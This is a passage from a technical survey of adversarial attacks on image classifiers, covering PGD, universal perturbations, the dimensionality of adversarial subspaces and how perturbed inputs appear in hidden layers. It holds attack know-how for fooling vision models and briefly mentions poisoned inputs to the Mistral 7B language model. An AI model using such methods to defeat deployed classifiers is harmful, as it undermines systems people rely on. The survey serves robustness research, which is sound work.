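Deng and colleagues also ran PGD on a convolutional network that tells odd MNIST digits from even ones. They searched for a perturbation that minimized the loss, started the attack there, and tracked how fast the loss rose. With small inputs it rose quickly even for r = 10, and with large ones it rose slowly even for r = 0.001. After a few rounds of adversarial training on 200 images, the attack still moved away from its low-loss starting point easily at an input scale of 0.1, but after many rounds this became much harder.

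The experiment doesn't test whether adversarial training traps PGD at mediocre peaks of the loss, because it started PGD in troughs, where the attacker is worst off. (Deng and colleagues call these troughs "local maxima" because they negate the loss and minimise it.) The slow escape also has a simpler explanation. The gradient of a squared loss contains the factor f − y, which approaches zero as the network learns the right answers, so the attack takes smaller and smaller steps. Deng and colleagues expect this in the later stages of training, but have no theorem for those stages. The usual L∞ version of PGD would largely avoid the problem, since it uses only the signs of the gradient and moves just as far when the gradient is tiny.

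### PGD as a power method

If a network's outputs are approximately linear in the pixels, we can use linear algebra to predict which directions it is most sensitive to. Let f now be the vector of class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Its Jacobian J is the matrix of the rates at which each score changes with each pixel, so f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ for small perturbations δ. The singular vectors v₁, v₂, … of J are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and J maps a unit step along vᵢ to a change in scores of length σᵢ. The dominant singular vector, v₁, has the largest σ, so εv₁ and −εv₁ are the perturbations of length ε that change the scores most, whatever the direction of that change.

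The power method is a standard way to compute v₁. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part along vᵢ by σᵢ² before the rescaling. If σ₂ is 0.8 times σ₁, the ratio of the v₂ part to the v₁ part is multiplied by 0.64 each round and falls to about 1% of its initial value after ten rounds.

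Roth and colleagues proved that PGD can perform exactly this calculation. The loss in this case is the distance that the scores move, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. Its gradient is JᵀJδ/‖Jδ‖, so the forward pass multiplies by J and backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ. PGD adds a multiple of this gradient to the current δ and projects the sum back into the budget. When the step size is very large, the old δ contributes little to the sum, so each step is nearly one round of the power method. The proof requires the limit of an infinite step size and a budget so small that no ReLU switches within it. The result also has versions for several other norms.

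The loss can have two optima here even though J is constant, because the loss isn't linear in δ. Its gradient depends on which way the scores have already moved. A run ends at εv₁ if its starting point has a positive component along v₁, and at −εv₁ if that component is negative, so two restarts may end with exactly opposite perturbations.

With cross-entropy loss, the attack resembles the power method less closely. The gradient is Jᵀu, where u is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the true label. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives more weight to singular vectors with a large σ, but the gradient's direction also depends on the label, so the attack need not converge to v₁.

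Roth and colleagues measured the alignment in a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD. The perturbations had high cosine similarity with the dominant singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, and lower similarity with the lower-ranked ones. A network with random weights didn't show this pattern. For every training method they tried, the alignment with v₁ of the class scores fell as the perturbations got larger. They attribute this to the growing deviation from linearity, which makes sense because J describes the network at the original image and PGD computes later gradients elsewhere.

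The number of optima doesn't necessarily grow when alignment with v₁ falls. All restarts on an image may turn towards the same new direction, or each may turn towards a different one. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing several endpoints per image with each other as well as with v₁. A separate question is whether different images have similar singular vectors, which some universal perturbations depend on.

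Adversarially trained networks kept a higher alignment than normally trained ones, and their last hidden layer stayed nearly linear up to the L2 budget used in training. In 2017, restarts on adversarially trained networks ended far apart too, which is unexpected given these properties. The norm may explain the difference, because those were L∞ attacks, which can move a pixel from one limit of its allowed range to the other even when the loss has only a tiny slope in that pixel. Running many restarts under both norms on the same network would test this with fairly little compute.

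### Why these measurements don't replace a robustness test

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded whole PGD runs to test whether one can tell how robust a network is from the path of an attack. He trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), one normally and two adversarially, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He measured accuracy under attack using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

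| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

To record the paths, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network, from one random start each, with a budget of ε = 0.1. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points, so Durgule concludes that the loss curve is an unreliable sign of robustness. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies are 73% and 75% and similar losses would be expected. Those losses are little evidence of how the networks behave at twice that budget.

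His measurements of the gradient support the warning better. He computed the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which shows how quickly the uphill direction turns. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. The gradient therefore turns much more sharply in the second network, even though the two are almost equally robust at this budget. In this comparison, a steadier gradient did not indicate that a network was much more or less robust.

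The examples above suggest why this can happen. Multiply the loss max(a·δ, b·δ) by 0.1, and the two optima stay where they were, 90° apart and with the same basins, but their losses fall to 0.1 and 0.09. If the network makes a mistake only when the loss exceeds 0.5, the attacker succeeds at both optima of the original loss and nowhere on the scaled one. The directions of the gradients determine where the optima are, while robustness also depends on how long the gradients are and how much the loss must rise before the label changes. A short gradient also needs only a small absolute change to turn through a large angle, which may be why the network trained with the larger budget had the less steady gradient. (The flatness of the loss around an optimum matters for another reason, as it may affect whether the perturbation fools other networks.)

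Durgule considers the number of steps before the first mistake more informative. It separates the normally trained network very clearly, since most of that network's mistakes come right after the first step. The accuracies in the table leave little room for this number to differ between the other two networks at ε = 0.1. Of the images each one classifies correctly, about 85% for the first and about 89% for the second are still classified correctly after all three restarts. If the 3,000 images are typical, at least that many should survive a single run, so for both networks most images have no first mistake to compare.

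## Perturbation directions shared by many inputs

The power method finds the direction a network is most sensitive to at one image. If the directions for different images are mostly the same, different attacks may well exploit the same features, and one universal perturbation might fool the network on many images.

### Comparing the gradients of different inputs

Dividing each gradient by its length keeps a few images with much longer gradients from dominating the matrix C defined at the start. C is now built from the resulting unit vectors ηᵢ of N images, so its eigenvalues add up to 1. The sum of the k largest, sₖ, is the average share of a gradient's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors. If s₁₀ is 0.6, ten directions account for 60% of the squared length on average. Gradients with random directions would give about k/d, where d is the number of pixel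 values, which is 1.3% for ten directions on MNIST. The share should be measured on images that were not used to build C, because N gradients always fit into N directions.

A universal perturbation needs images whose gradients share a sign as well as a direction. A gradient and its negative contribute equally to C, so C's eigenvectors don't show the sign. For example, the linear classifier of 3s and 7s has an s₁ of 1, but adding ε·sign(w) fools it on only one of the two digits.

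The way networks compute gives some reason to expect sharing. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write a ReLU network without bias terms as a product of matrices:

F = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

The W are the weights of the layers, and each D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which units are active. Only the D depend on the input. The gradient of any class score is a row of F, so for every image it is a combination of the rows of W₁. If the first layer amplifies some pixel patterns far more than others, the gradients for all images will tend to have larger components along those patterns.

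*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) compares finished perturbations instead of gradients. It reports the singular values of a matrix whose columns are the perturbations for individual MNIST test images. The singular values fell quickly, so most of the perturbations lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. They fell more slowly for an adversarially trained network, which suggests that the perturbations used to attack it had less in common.

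### Universal perturbations

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single perturbation by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's predicted label, they added the smallest further change that took the image across the decision boundary, then projected the sum back within a size limit. They used 10,000 ImageNet training images and let each pixel value change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The final perturbation changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network.

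They then looked for common directions that might explain this. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label and scaled it to length 1. This perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it crosses. The singular values of the matrix of these vectors fell much faster than those of random vectors. A random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors fooled CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, on nearly 38% of new images. A random vector of the same length from the whole pixel space fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

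Shuffling the images before the search gave a different universal perturbation each time. Five perturbations found this way for GoogLeNet looked alike, but no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.1. A similarity of 0.1 is far above the chance level of about 0.003 for vectors of 150,528 pixel values, and is typical of two random vectors in 100 dimensions. So the searches may well have picked different directions from one shared space of a hundred or more dimensions.

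A simpler construction needs no decision boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, took the Jacobian J(xⱼ) of a hidden layer at each image xⱼ in a small batch and stacked these matrices on top of each other. They then looked for the perturbation that changes the layer's activations most over the whole batch:

maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q  subject to  ‖δ‖ₚ = ε

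If both norms are Euclidean, the sum equals δᵀ(Σⱼ J(xⱼ)ᵀJ(xⱼ))δ, and the best δ lies along the top eigenvector of the matrix in brackets. This matrix is built like C, except that each image contributes one gradient for every unit in the layer, and the gradients are not normalised. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose p = ∞ and q = 10 and solved the problem with a generalised power method.

With a batch of 64 images and a budget of 10 out of 255, the best perturbation fooled VGG-19 on more than 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images. The best layers of VGG-16 and ResNet50 gave fooling rates of 52% and 44%. A batch of only 16 images still gave 56% on VGG-19, which would be surprising if every image had its own unrelated sensitive directions. Layers close to the input mostly worked better than late ones, as one might expect if much of the sharing comes from the first weights. A larger singular value did not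 guarantee a higher fooling rate, since in VGG-16 a layer with a singular value of 6,283 gave 50% and one with 1,166 gave 52%. The singular value measures how far the activations move, and some large movements leave the label unchanged.

These ImageNet results are now about ten years old. A recent test of the same idea concerns neural networks that recover a message from a noisy radio signal. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, prove that the top eigenvector is the best common direction in a particular sense. Suppose the gradient qᵢ of the loss at signal i changes by at most β times the distance moved. A step of length t along a unit vector v then raises the loss by at least t(v·qᵢ) − βt²/2. The best t makes this (v·qᵢ)²/2β, and its average over all signals is largest when v is the top eigenvector of the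 matrix of the qᵢ. (The best t can be negative, so this is again a result about directions without signs.)

Lei and colleagues tested one decoder on one code. It decoded about one message block in 2,200 incorrectly without an attack, and one in 1,700 when they added a random vector to every signal. A universal perturbation from repeated gradient steps raised the error rate to one in 360, and the top eigenvector raised it to one in 150, all within the same limit on length. Their theorem gives a sample size far larger than such experiments need. For unit gradients with 784 components and a gap of 0.1 between the first two eigenvalues, it requires about 140,000 samples for 95% confidence that the estimated eigenvector is within 30° of the true one.

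Universal perturbations are harder to construct than ordinary ones because they have to work on images and networks that the attacker hasn't seen (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*). *LAMP* (2026) extends universal perturbations to models that take several images at once.

### What the low-dimensionality theorem proves

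In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) connect the eigenvalues to the success of an attack. They consider a two-class classifier that labels an input positive when f(x) is above zero. The attacker starts from inputs labelled positive and tries to push f down to zero, using only perturbations in the space V spanned by the top k eigenvectors.

Let Z be the squared length of the part of η that lies in V. Its average over inputs is sₖ, and it can't exceed 1. If the average is close to the maximum, few inputs can have a small Z. More exactly, the part of η in V is shorter than α for at most a fraction

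ρ = (1 − sₖ)/(1 − α²)

of the inputs. With sₖ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, ρ is 27%, so for at least 73% of inputs the gradient has half its length or more inside V.

To get from there to a fooling rate, Dohmatob and colleagues make two further assumptions. The gradient must have length at least β on all but a fraction γ of the inputs, and between two points it may change by at most L times their distance. Then, as long as the L2 budget ε is no larger than αβ/L, the attacker succeeds on at least a fraction

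P( f(X)/‖∇f(X)‖ ≤ αε/2 ) − ρ − γ

of the inputs. The ratio f/‖∇f‖ would be the distance to the decision boundary if f were linear. If it is at most ε/4 for 90% of the inputs and γ is zero, the attacker can fool the classifier on at least 63% without leaving V.

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so ReLU networks violate the second assumption. Dohmatob and colleagues have another version of their result for networks whose gradient stays almost constant within some radius. They prove that very wide networks with random hidden weights meet this condition, but rely on measurements for trained networks.

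The theorem guarantees almost nothing for a small k if the eigenvalues are all about equal, and it doesn't prove that training produces a few large ones. Dohmatob and colleagues checked the eigenvalues on 1,000 examples for each of several small networks, including one that they trained to tell MNIST 0s from 8s. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the top eigenvector worked as a universal perturbation on separate test images. They subtracted the average gradient before forming the matrix, which would make the matrix zero if all the gradients were identical, so they probably understated the sharing.

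For k above 1, the attacker may choose a different perturbation in V for each input, so a high sₖ doesn't guarantee a universal perturbation. A universal perturbation can also exist without shared gradient directions. In an example from Dohmatob and colleagues, the positive class fills a ball of radius 1 evenly. The gradients point towards the centre from all sides, so all the eigenvalues are equal. But in 784 dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, and moving every point by 0.2 in any single direction takes at least 98% of them out of the ball. A random direction therefore works as well as any other here. On CaffeNet, by contrast, the universal perturbation fooled the network far more often than random vectors did.

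### What the figure of 25 dimensions counts

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of the size of an adversarial space. For each image, they looked for as many perpendicular perturbations as possible that all fool the network. In the linear approximation, a perturbation works if its component along the gradient is long enough. If this requires a cosine of at least α with the gradient, at most 1/α² perpendicular perturbations can work, because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. For example, if perturbations can be ten times as long as an attack along the gradient needs to be, α is 1/10 and up to 100 perpendicular perturbations can work.

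On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues allowed perturbations with an L2 length of 5, the length of a change that turns 25 pixels from black to white. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations per image for one fully connected network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second one. The figure of about 25 dimensions comes from the 24.87 average. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

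The figure of 25 is the average number of directions around a single image, and those directions may be quite different for another image. The number also depends on the perturbation budget. In the linear approximation, doubling the budget allows four times as many perpendicular perturbations, even though they all exploit the same gradient. Even a linear classifier, whose gradients span one dimension, could therefore have 25 of them.

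More recent studies also often measure one input at a time. Johnson and Rim cite the estimate as a reason to restrict adversarial training to a few directions, which they compute for each image from the network's weights and active units. Removing these directions from the perturbations reduced the success rate of attacks on an MNIST network from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. The attacks therefore seem to depend heavily on a small set of directions for each image, though the sets may differ between images.

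Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that the gradient of the loss at any point is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that means at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. This limit applies to each image separately, so it doesn't show that images share directions. If their class scores had unrelated gradients, 151 images would be enough to span the whole pixel space. Better evidence of sharing comes from the paper's experiments with an attack that sees only the target network's outputs and guesses directions at random. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs, on gradients from other images and another network. Restricting the guesses to the space the autoencoder had learned made the attack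 succeed more often and with fewer queries.

### Random subspaces as a baseline

A random subspace often contains adversarial examples, so an attack that succeeds inside a small subspace is not remarkable in itself. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, 2023) tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by running PGD inside a new random subspace for each image. The success rate fell markedly only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the input's dimensions.

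For a space of k dimensions, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity, ε·(k/d) for an L∞ budget and ε·√(k/d) for an L2 budget. A linear model predicts both. A random space contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, so an L2 attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs ten times the budget. Under the L∞ norm, each pixel adds ε times its slope to the loss, so an attacker who can change only 1% of the pixels needs a hundred times the budget.

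If sₖ is 0.6 for ten directions on MNIST, those directions contain about 77% of a typical gradient's length. Ten random directions would contain about 11%, so an attacker restricted to the random directions would need roughly seven times the budget of one restricted to the first ten.

### One perturbation, a hundred chosen labels

Universal perturbations mostly push images towards the same few labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called dominant labels. Their algorithm was not designed to target these labels. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) showed that a single perturbation can also push images towards many different labels. He gave each of n images a random target label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then optimised one perturbation, added to all the images, to minimise the average loss on these targets. On ResNet50 at full resolution, he reached every target for up to about 160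 images at once. Images of random noise worked about as well as photographs. The perturbations were considerably larger than the usual L∞ limit of 8/255.

Fort used a toy model to estimate how many regions with a confident label surround an image. It assumes that:

- each image has N such regions within reach;
- their arrangement around one image is unrelated to that around another;
- a candidate perturbation takes every image into some confident region, and all C classes are equally likely there.

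A candidate then gives one image its target label with probability 1/C, and all n images theirs with probability (1/C)ⁿ. With N candidates, one can expect a success if N·(1/C)ⁿ is at least 1, so the largest possible n gives

N ≈ exp(n · log C)

For 100 images and 1,000 classes, n · log C is about 691, and N is about 10³⁰⁰.

This estimate depends mostly on its assumptions. Suppose there are two classes and n pixels, and the label of image i changes when pixel i rises by more than 0.5. One perturbation can then give the n images any of the 2ⁿ combinations of labels, so the formula puts N at 2ⁿ, even though each image has only two regions around it. The multi-attack works in this example because each image responds to a different pixel. The same could happen in a deep network. Giving an image a chosen label out of 1,000 means satisfying 999 conditions, one for each competing class, so 100 images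 require 99,900. If the network were linear around each image and the gradients were independent, 150,528 pixel values would be enough to satisfy them all, at least without a limit on the perturbation's size.

This linear account is also incomplete. It predicts that the number of images grows with the square of the resolution, but Fort, judging by eye, found that it grew with the logarithm. He also found a plane through the pixel space around one image in which the regions for "laptop" spell out three letters. A linear classifier can't produce that, because each of its classes occupies a single convex region. So the space around one image contains more regions than there are classes, but 10³⁰⁰ is an extrapolation from the toy model, not a count. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) provides other evidence that many labels are near an image. It reports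 that reaching a chosen label takes only a slightly larger perturbation than reaching any wrong label, and that the gap narrows as the number of input dimensions increases.

### How both can be true

A few strong shared directions leave plenty of room for private ones. Suppose the unit gradient of every image is

ηᵢ = 0.45u + 0.89pᵢ

where u is the same for all images and the pᵢ are perpendicular to u and to each other. The shared direction carries 20% of the squared length, about 30,000 times what chance would give in 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation along u has the same effect on every image, and it needs to be only 2.2 times as long as an attack designed for one image.

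Suppose an attacker wants to raise a score on some of 100 images and lower it on the others. Adding up the private directions with the right signs achieves this for any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns. The perturbation has to be about 11 times as long as an attack on one image, because its length is spread over 100 perpendicular directions. This agrees with the large perturbations in Fort's experiments and with the dominant labels, since a push along u is the same for all images.

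Removing the top 100 eigenvectors of C from both kinds of perturbation could test the explanation. If it is right, a universal perturbation should lose most of its effect, while a multi-attack on a hundred images should still reach most of its targets.

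## Where adversarial inputs land in a network's hidden layers

Perturbations that look unrelated in pixels can still have the same effect inside a network, as the two orthogonal perturbations in the four-pixel example did. There is plenty of evidence that adversarial inputs with the same wrong label resemble each other near the output, but almost any successful attack must produce some of this resemblance.

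### How to compare hidden activations

Distance and cosine similarity compare two activation vectors directly. Cosine similarity needs a different baseline than in pixel space. ReLU activations are never negative, so even unrelated vectors tend to have positive cosine similarity. If the activations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, with negative values set to zero, the cosine similarity of two vectors is about 0.32. Subtracting the average activations of many unperturbed images removes most of this baseline similarity.

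A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations, for example to tell adversarial inputs from normal ones. If the probe works on new inputs, the layer encodes the difference along some direction, although the network may not use that direction. Success on the training inputs alone is weak evidence, because in a layer with 512 activations a probe can separate almost any 513 inputs into any two groups.

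Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used its linear version:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds a layer's activations for one image, and the same row of Y holds, for example, the activations for that image after an attack. The experimenter first subtracts each column's mean from its entries. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images are arranged the same way relative to each other in X and Y, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

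CKA can't detect the clearest case of a shared feature. If an attack adds the same vector to every image's activations, subtracting the means removes it, and CKA stays at 1. CKA also stays at 1 if a layer represents ten classes by ten perpendicular vectors and the attack turns all dogs into cats, all cats into lorries and so on, with a different destination for each class. If the attack instead sends each image to one of the nine wrong classes at random, CKA falls to about 0.01. Cianfarani and colleagues say that CKA can also miss the deletion of components that matter a lot for accuracy, but they argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons.

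Two-dimensional projections plot each input's activations as a point on a map. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions in which the activations vary most. t-SNE and UMAP prioritise keeping near neighbours together over preserving large distances, so cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters are hard to interpret. Steinberg and Munro (2021) devised a score for such maps in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*. For each adversarial image, they find the nearest normal image on the map and check whether its class matches the label the network gave the adversarial image.

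The test used an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and the 512 activations of its penultimate layer, just before the class scores. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started at δ = 0, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives the share of adversarial images that pass the check, averaged over 100 maps.

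| Projection | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 29.0% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| t-SNE | 85.5% | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| UMAP | 86.2% | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| UMAP, fit to normal images only | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The scores in the last row are hardly better than guessing among ten classes, so this kind of map can be badly misleading about adversarial inputs. The Carlini–Wagner attack's low scores may instead arise because it stops just past the decision boundary, where the nearest normal image may belong to the original class. Repeating the check in all 512 dimensions would show whether the map causes the low scores.

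### Clusters around the target class

Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, report that adversarial inputs form clusters of their own, which overlap those of normal inputs. They trained a network on MNIST to place the images of each digit i near a fixed centre μᵢ in a ten-dimensional space. The network's answer is the digit with the nearest centre. They then ran a targeted PGD attack with ε = 0.3 that minimised

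‖H(x + δ) − μᵢ‖

where H is the network's output and i is the target digit. On a t-SNE map, the adversarial images gathered near the centre of their target class. Joe and colleagues hadn't expected this, since the original images came from the other nine digits and don't look like the target.

But this attack succeeds to the extent that it moves images close to μᵢ. A perfect attack would put every image exactly on that point, whichever features it used, so the clusters show little more than that the attack worked. Joe and colleagues also found overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detectors of adversarial inputs, where the same problem probably applies to a lesser degree.

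The detector built by Joe and colleagues is more interesting evidence. During training, they repeatedly attacked the current network and gave the successful adversarial images their own centre, away from the centres of the ten classes. This improved the worst-case attack success ratio by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10 compared with existing detectors. They conclude that the network had learned properties that adversarial images have in common. That may be right, but they also trained the network to give failed attacks their original labels, which is ordinary adversarial training and could explain part of the gain. A network without this training also may not represent the common properties in the same way.

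### What success already guarantees

The last layer of a typical classifier computes the score of class t as wₜ·h + bₜ, where h is the penultimate activation vector and wₜ and bₜ are the weights and the constant for that class. For "gibbon" to win, its score has to exceed that of every other class, so h must satisfy

(wₜ − wⱼ)·h > bⱼ − bₜ  for every other class j.

A small calculation shows how much similarity these conditions can produce. Suppose the penultimate layer has 512 activations and each adversarial input produces the activation vector h = w + r. All the inputs share w, a vector of length 1 that raises the target score, while r has length 1 and a random direction that differs for each input. Two such inputs share only the direction they need to get the target label, yet their cosine similarity is about 0.5, compared with a typical chance level of about 0.04.

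Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, propose that a network can give many inputs the same output only if their activations become more and more alike towards the last layers. Strictly, this is only necessary at the end, because a network could keep two groups of inputs far apart until its last hidden layer and merge them there. In practice the merging is probably gradual, so similarity a few layers before the output may still be mostly a by-product of the attack's success.

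Several controls can separate this by-product from additional shared features:

- Compare adversarial inputs with natural images that get the same label, the baseline described at the start.
- Use the same target and the same confidence for all attacks, since a higher target score requires a larger change along the same direction.
- Measure earlier layers, and compare the changes there with those from random noise of the same size.
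- Remove the directions that affect the output. With ten classes, the probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the penultimate layer. If that layer has 512 activations, similarity in the remaining 503 directions is not a condition of success.

### Two attacks with the same target and confidence

In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) attacked ten ImageNet networks with BIM and with an evolutionary algorithm that uses no gradients, only the network's output probabilities. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. To keep the target and confidence nearly constant, both had to reach a probability of at least 0.999 for the same randomly chosen target class. Both attacks succeeded on 437 image-network pairs, drawn from 84 original photographs.

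Chitic and colleagues sorted the units of the penultimate layer by their weights in the last layer. A unit with a positive weight for a class is evidence for that class, and a unit with a negative weight is evidence against it. Most units count for or against both classes, so the groups overlap. The results for ResNet-50 are typical of eight of the ten networks:

| Units in the penultimate layer | Share that rose (evolutionary / BIM) | Average change (evolutionary / BIM) |
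|---|---|---|
| For the target class | 75% / 73% | +0.30 / +0.32 |
| Against the target class | 46% / 48% | −0.04 / −0.05 |
| For the original class | 46% / 46% | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Against the original class | 66% / 66% | +0.17 / +0.20 |

In the two VGG networks, half or more of the units did not change, but those that did mostly followed the same pattern.

The rise in the first row is expected because the target had to reach 0.999. The third row is more informative. Both attacks left the evidence for the original class almost unchanged and instead added evidence against that class. The two perturbations were otherwise quite different. The evolutionary algorithm produced something like white noise, with all spatial frequencies about equally strong, whereas BIM produced mostly low frequencies.

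These results don't show that the attacks raised the same units. If one attack had raised a random 75% of the target class's units and the other had independently raised a random 73%, only about 55% of the units would have risen in both cases. The overlap between the two sets would measure shared features better than the size of each set, and one could calculate it from the same activations.

With this method, Chitic and colleagues found no sign of shared features in the earlier, convolutional layers, where adversarial perturbations gave the same results as random noise. They conclude that those layers need a more detailed method, which is reasonable, since counting rising and falling activations would miss a pattern that involves specific units.

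### Different attacks in one class's region

In Steinberg and Munro's maps, different attacks can land in different parts of the same class's region. They ran untargeted attacks on the 9,276 test images that their network classified correctly, with ε = 3/255 for FGSM and BIM. Many of the altered aeroplanes landed between the aeroplane and bird clusters. Altered cars filled much of the lorry cluster, and altered birds spread most widely. Among the aeroplanes that reached the ship cluster, those altered by FGSM were mostly on the left and those altered by BIM on the right.

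FGSM and BIM both use gradients, but they took images of the same class to different sides of the cluster. This may be evidence against a common destination, or the left and right sides might simply correspond to lower and higher confidence. FGSM takes one step and BIM took ten, so BIM probably reached higher confidence. Steinberg and Munro used parametric UMAP, a neural network that learns the map, and fit it to normal images only. Its scores were 82% for FGSM and 98% for BIM, which are high enough to trust which cluster most points lie in but don't guarantee their positions within it.

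*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* compares attacks without a map. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, and counts the active features at several layers of ResNet18. In the last group of layers, PGD inputs activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM inputs activated only 1.02 times as many. In the earlier layers, both ratios were between about 1.1 and 1.4. (The paper's explanation is interference between overlapping features.)

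PGD inputs can get the label of a normal image and still have unusual activations near the output. This is consistent with the overlapping clusters on t-SNE maps, since an input can agree with its target class in the few directions that determine the label and differ from it in most others. But the ratio of 2.8 doesn't show whether different PGD inputs activate the same additional features. It may also partly reflect the autoencoder, which might need more features to describe any vector unlike those in its training data.

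### From the first layer to the last

Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks' representations of clean and perturbed images at every layer, using CKA, a measure of similarity. They used a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and ResNets for two small subsets of ImageNet with ε = 4/255. In the normally trained networks, CKA was high in the early layers (about the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) and fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

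An attack can succeed even when similarity is high. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.6% accurate on clean test images and 44.2% accurate under attack, so the attack changed about half of its correct answers. Adversarial images could also share a feature in the early layers despite the high CKA there, because CKA ignores any shift common to all the images. An experimenter would have to average the shift, h(x + δ) − h(x), over the images to find such a feature.

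In the ten-class example above, CKA stays at 1 when all the images of a class move to one wrong class, and falls almost to zero when they scatter at random. The near-zero value at the end therefore suggests that an untargeted attack sends images of one class to several wrong classes, as happened with the altered birds on Steinberg and Munro's maps.

The change may happen abruptly. For *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the researchers measured the change at every layer under adversarial attacks and under harmless transformations, which are a useful control. Their measure of amplification is how much the change grows from one layer to the next:

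‖hₖ₊₁(x′) − hₖ₊₁(x)‖ / ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖

Under attack, unusually large amplification was much more frequent than under harmless transformations, and it occurred at only a few transitions between layers. A change that grows by a factor of 1.2 at each of 20 transitions ends up about 38 times as large, and so does one that grows by 3.4 at three transitions and stays constant at the rest. If the large jumps occur at the same transitions for most images, those would be good places to look for shared features. (In the language model Mistral 7B, clean and poisoned inputs diverge around layer 12 on a topological measure in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025).)

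Universal perturbations have a more visible effect in the late layers. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) added one perturbation with a chosen target class to a random set of clean images. At deep layers, entropy was abnormally low for the perturbed images compared with the clean ones. The paper interprets this as the network reaching a confident prediction at an earlier layer than usual, and suggests that this happens because the perturbation contains dominant features that override those of the image.

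This fits the idea that all images are pushed in a shared direction, though here the direction is shared because the attacker adds the same δ to every image. Low entropy could also come from high confidence in the target class, regardless of the features. The right comparison would be with natural images that the network assigns to this class with equal confidence.

### An attacker can choose the destination

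Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked a hidden layer directly. Their attack takes a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and tries to give x the guide's activations at a chosen layer k. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the optimisation problem, which in the notation used so far is

minimise ‖hₖ(x + δ) − hₖ(g)‖²  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ < ε.

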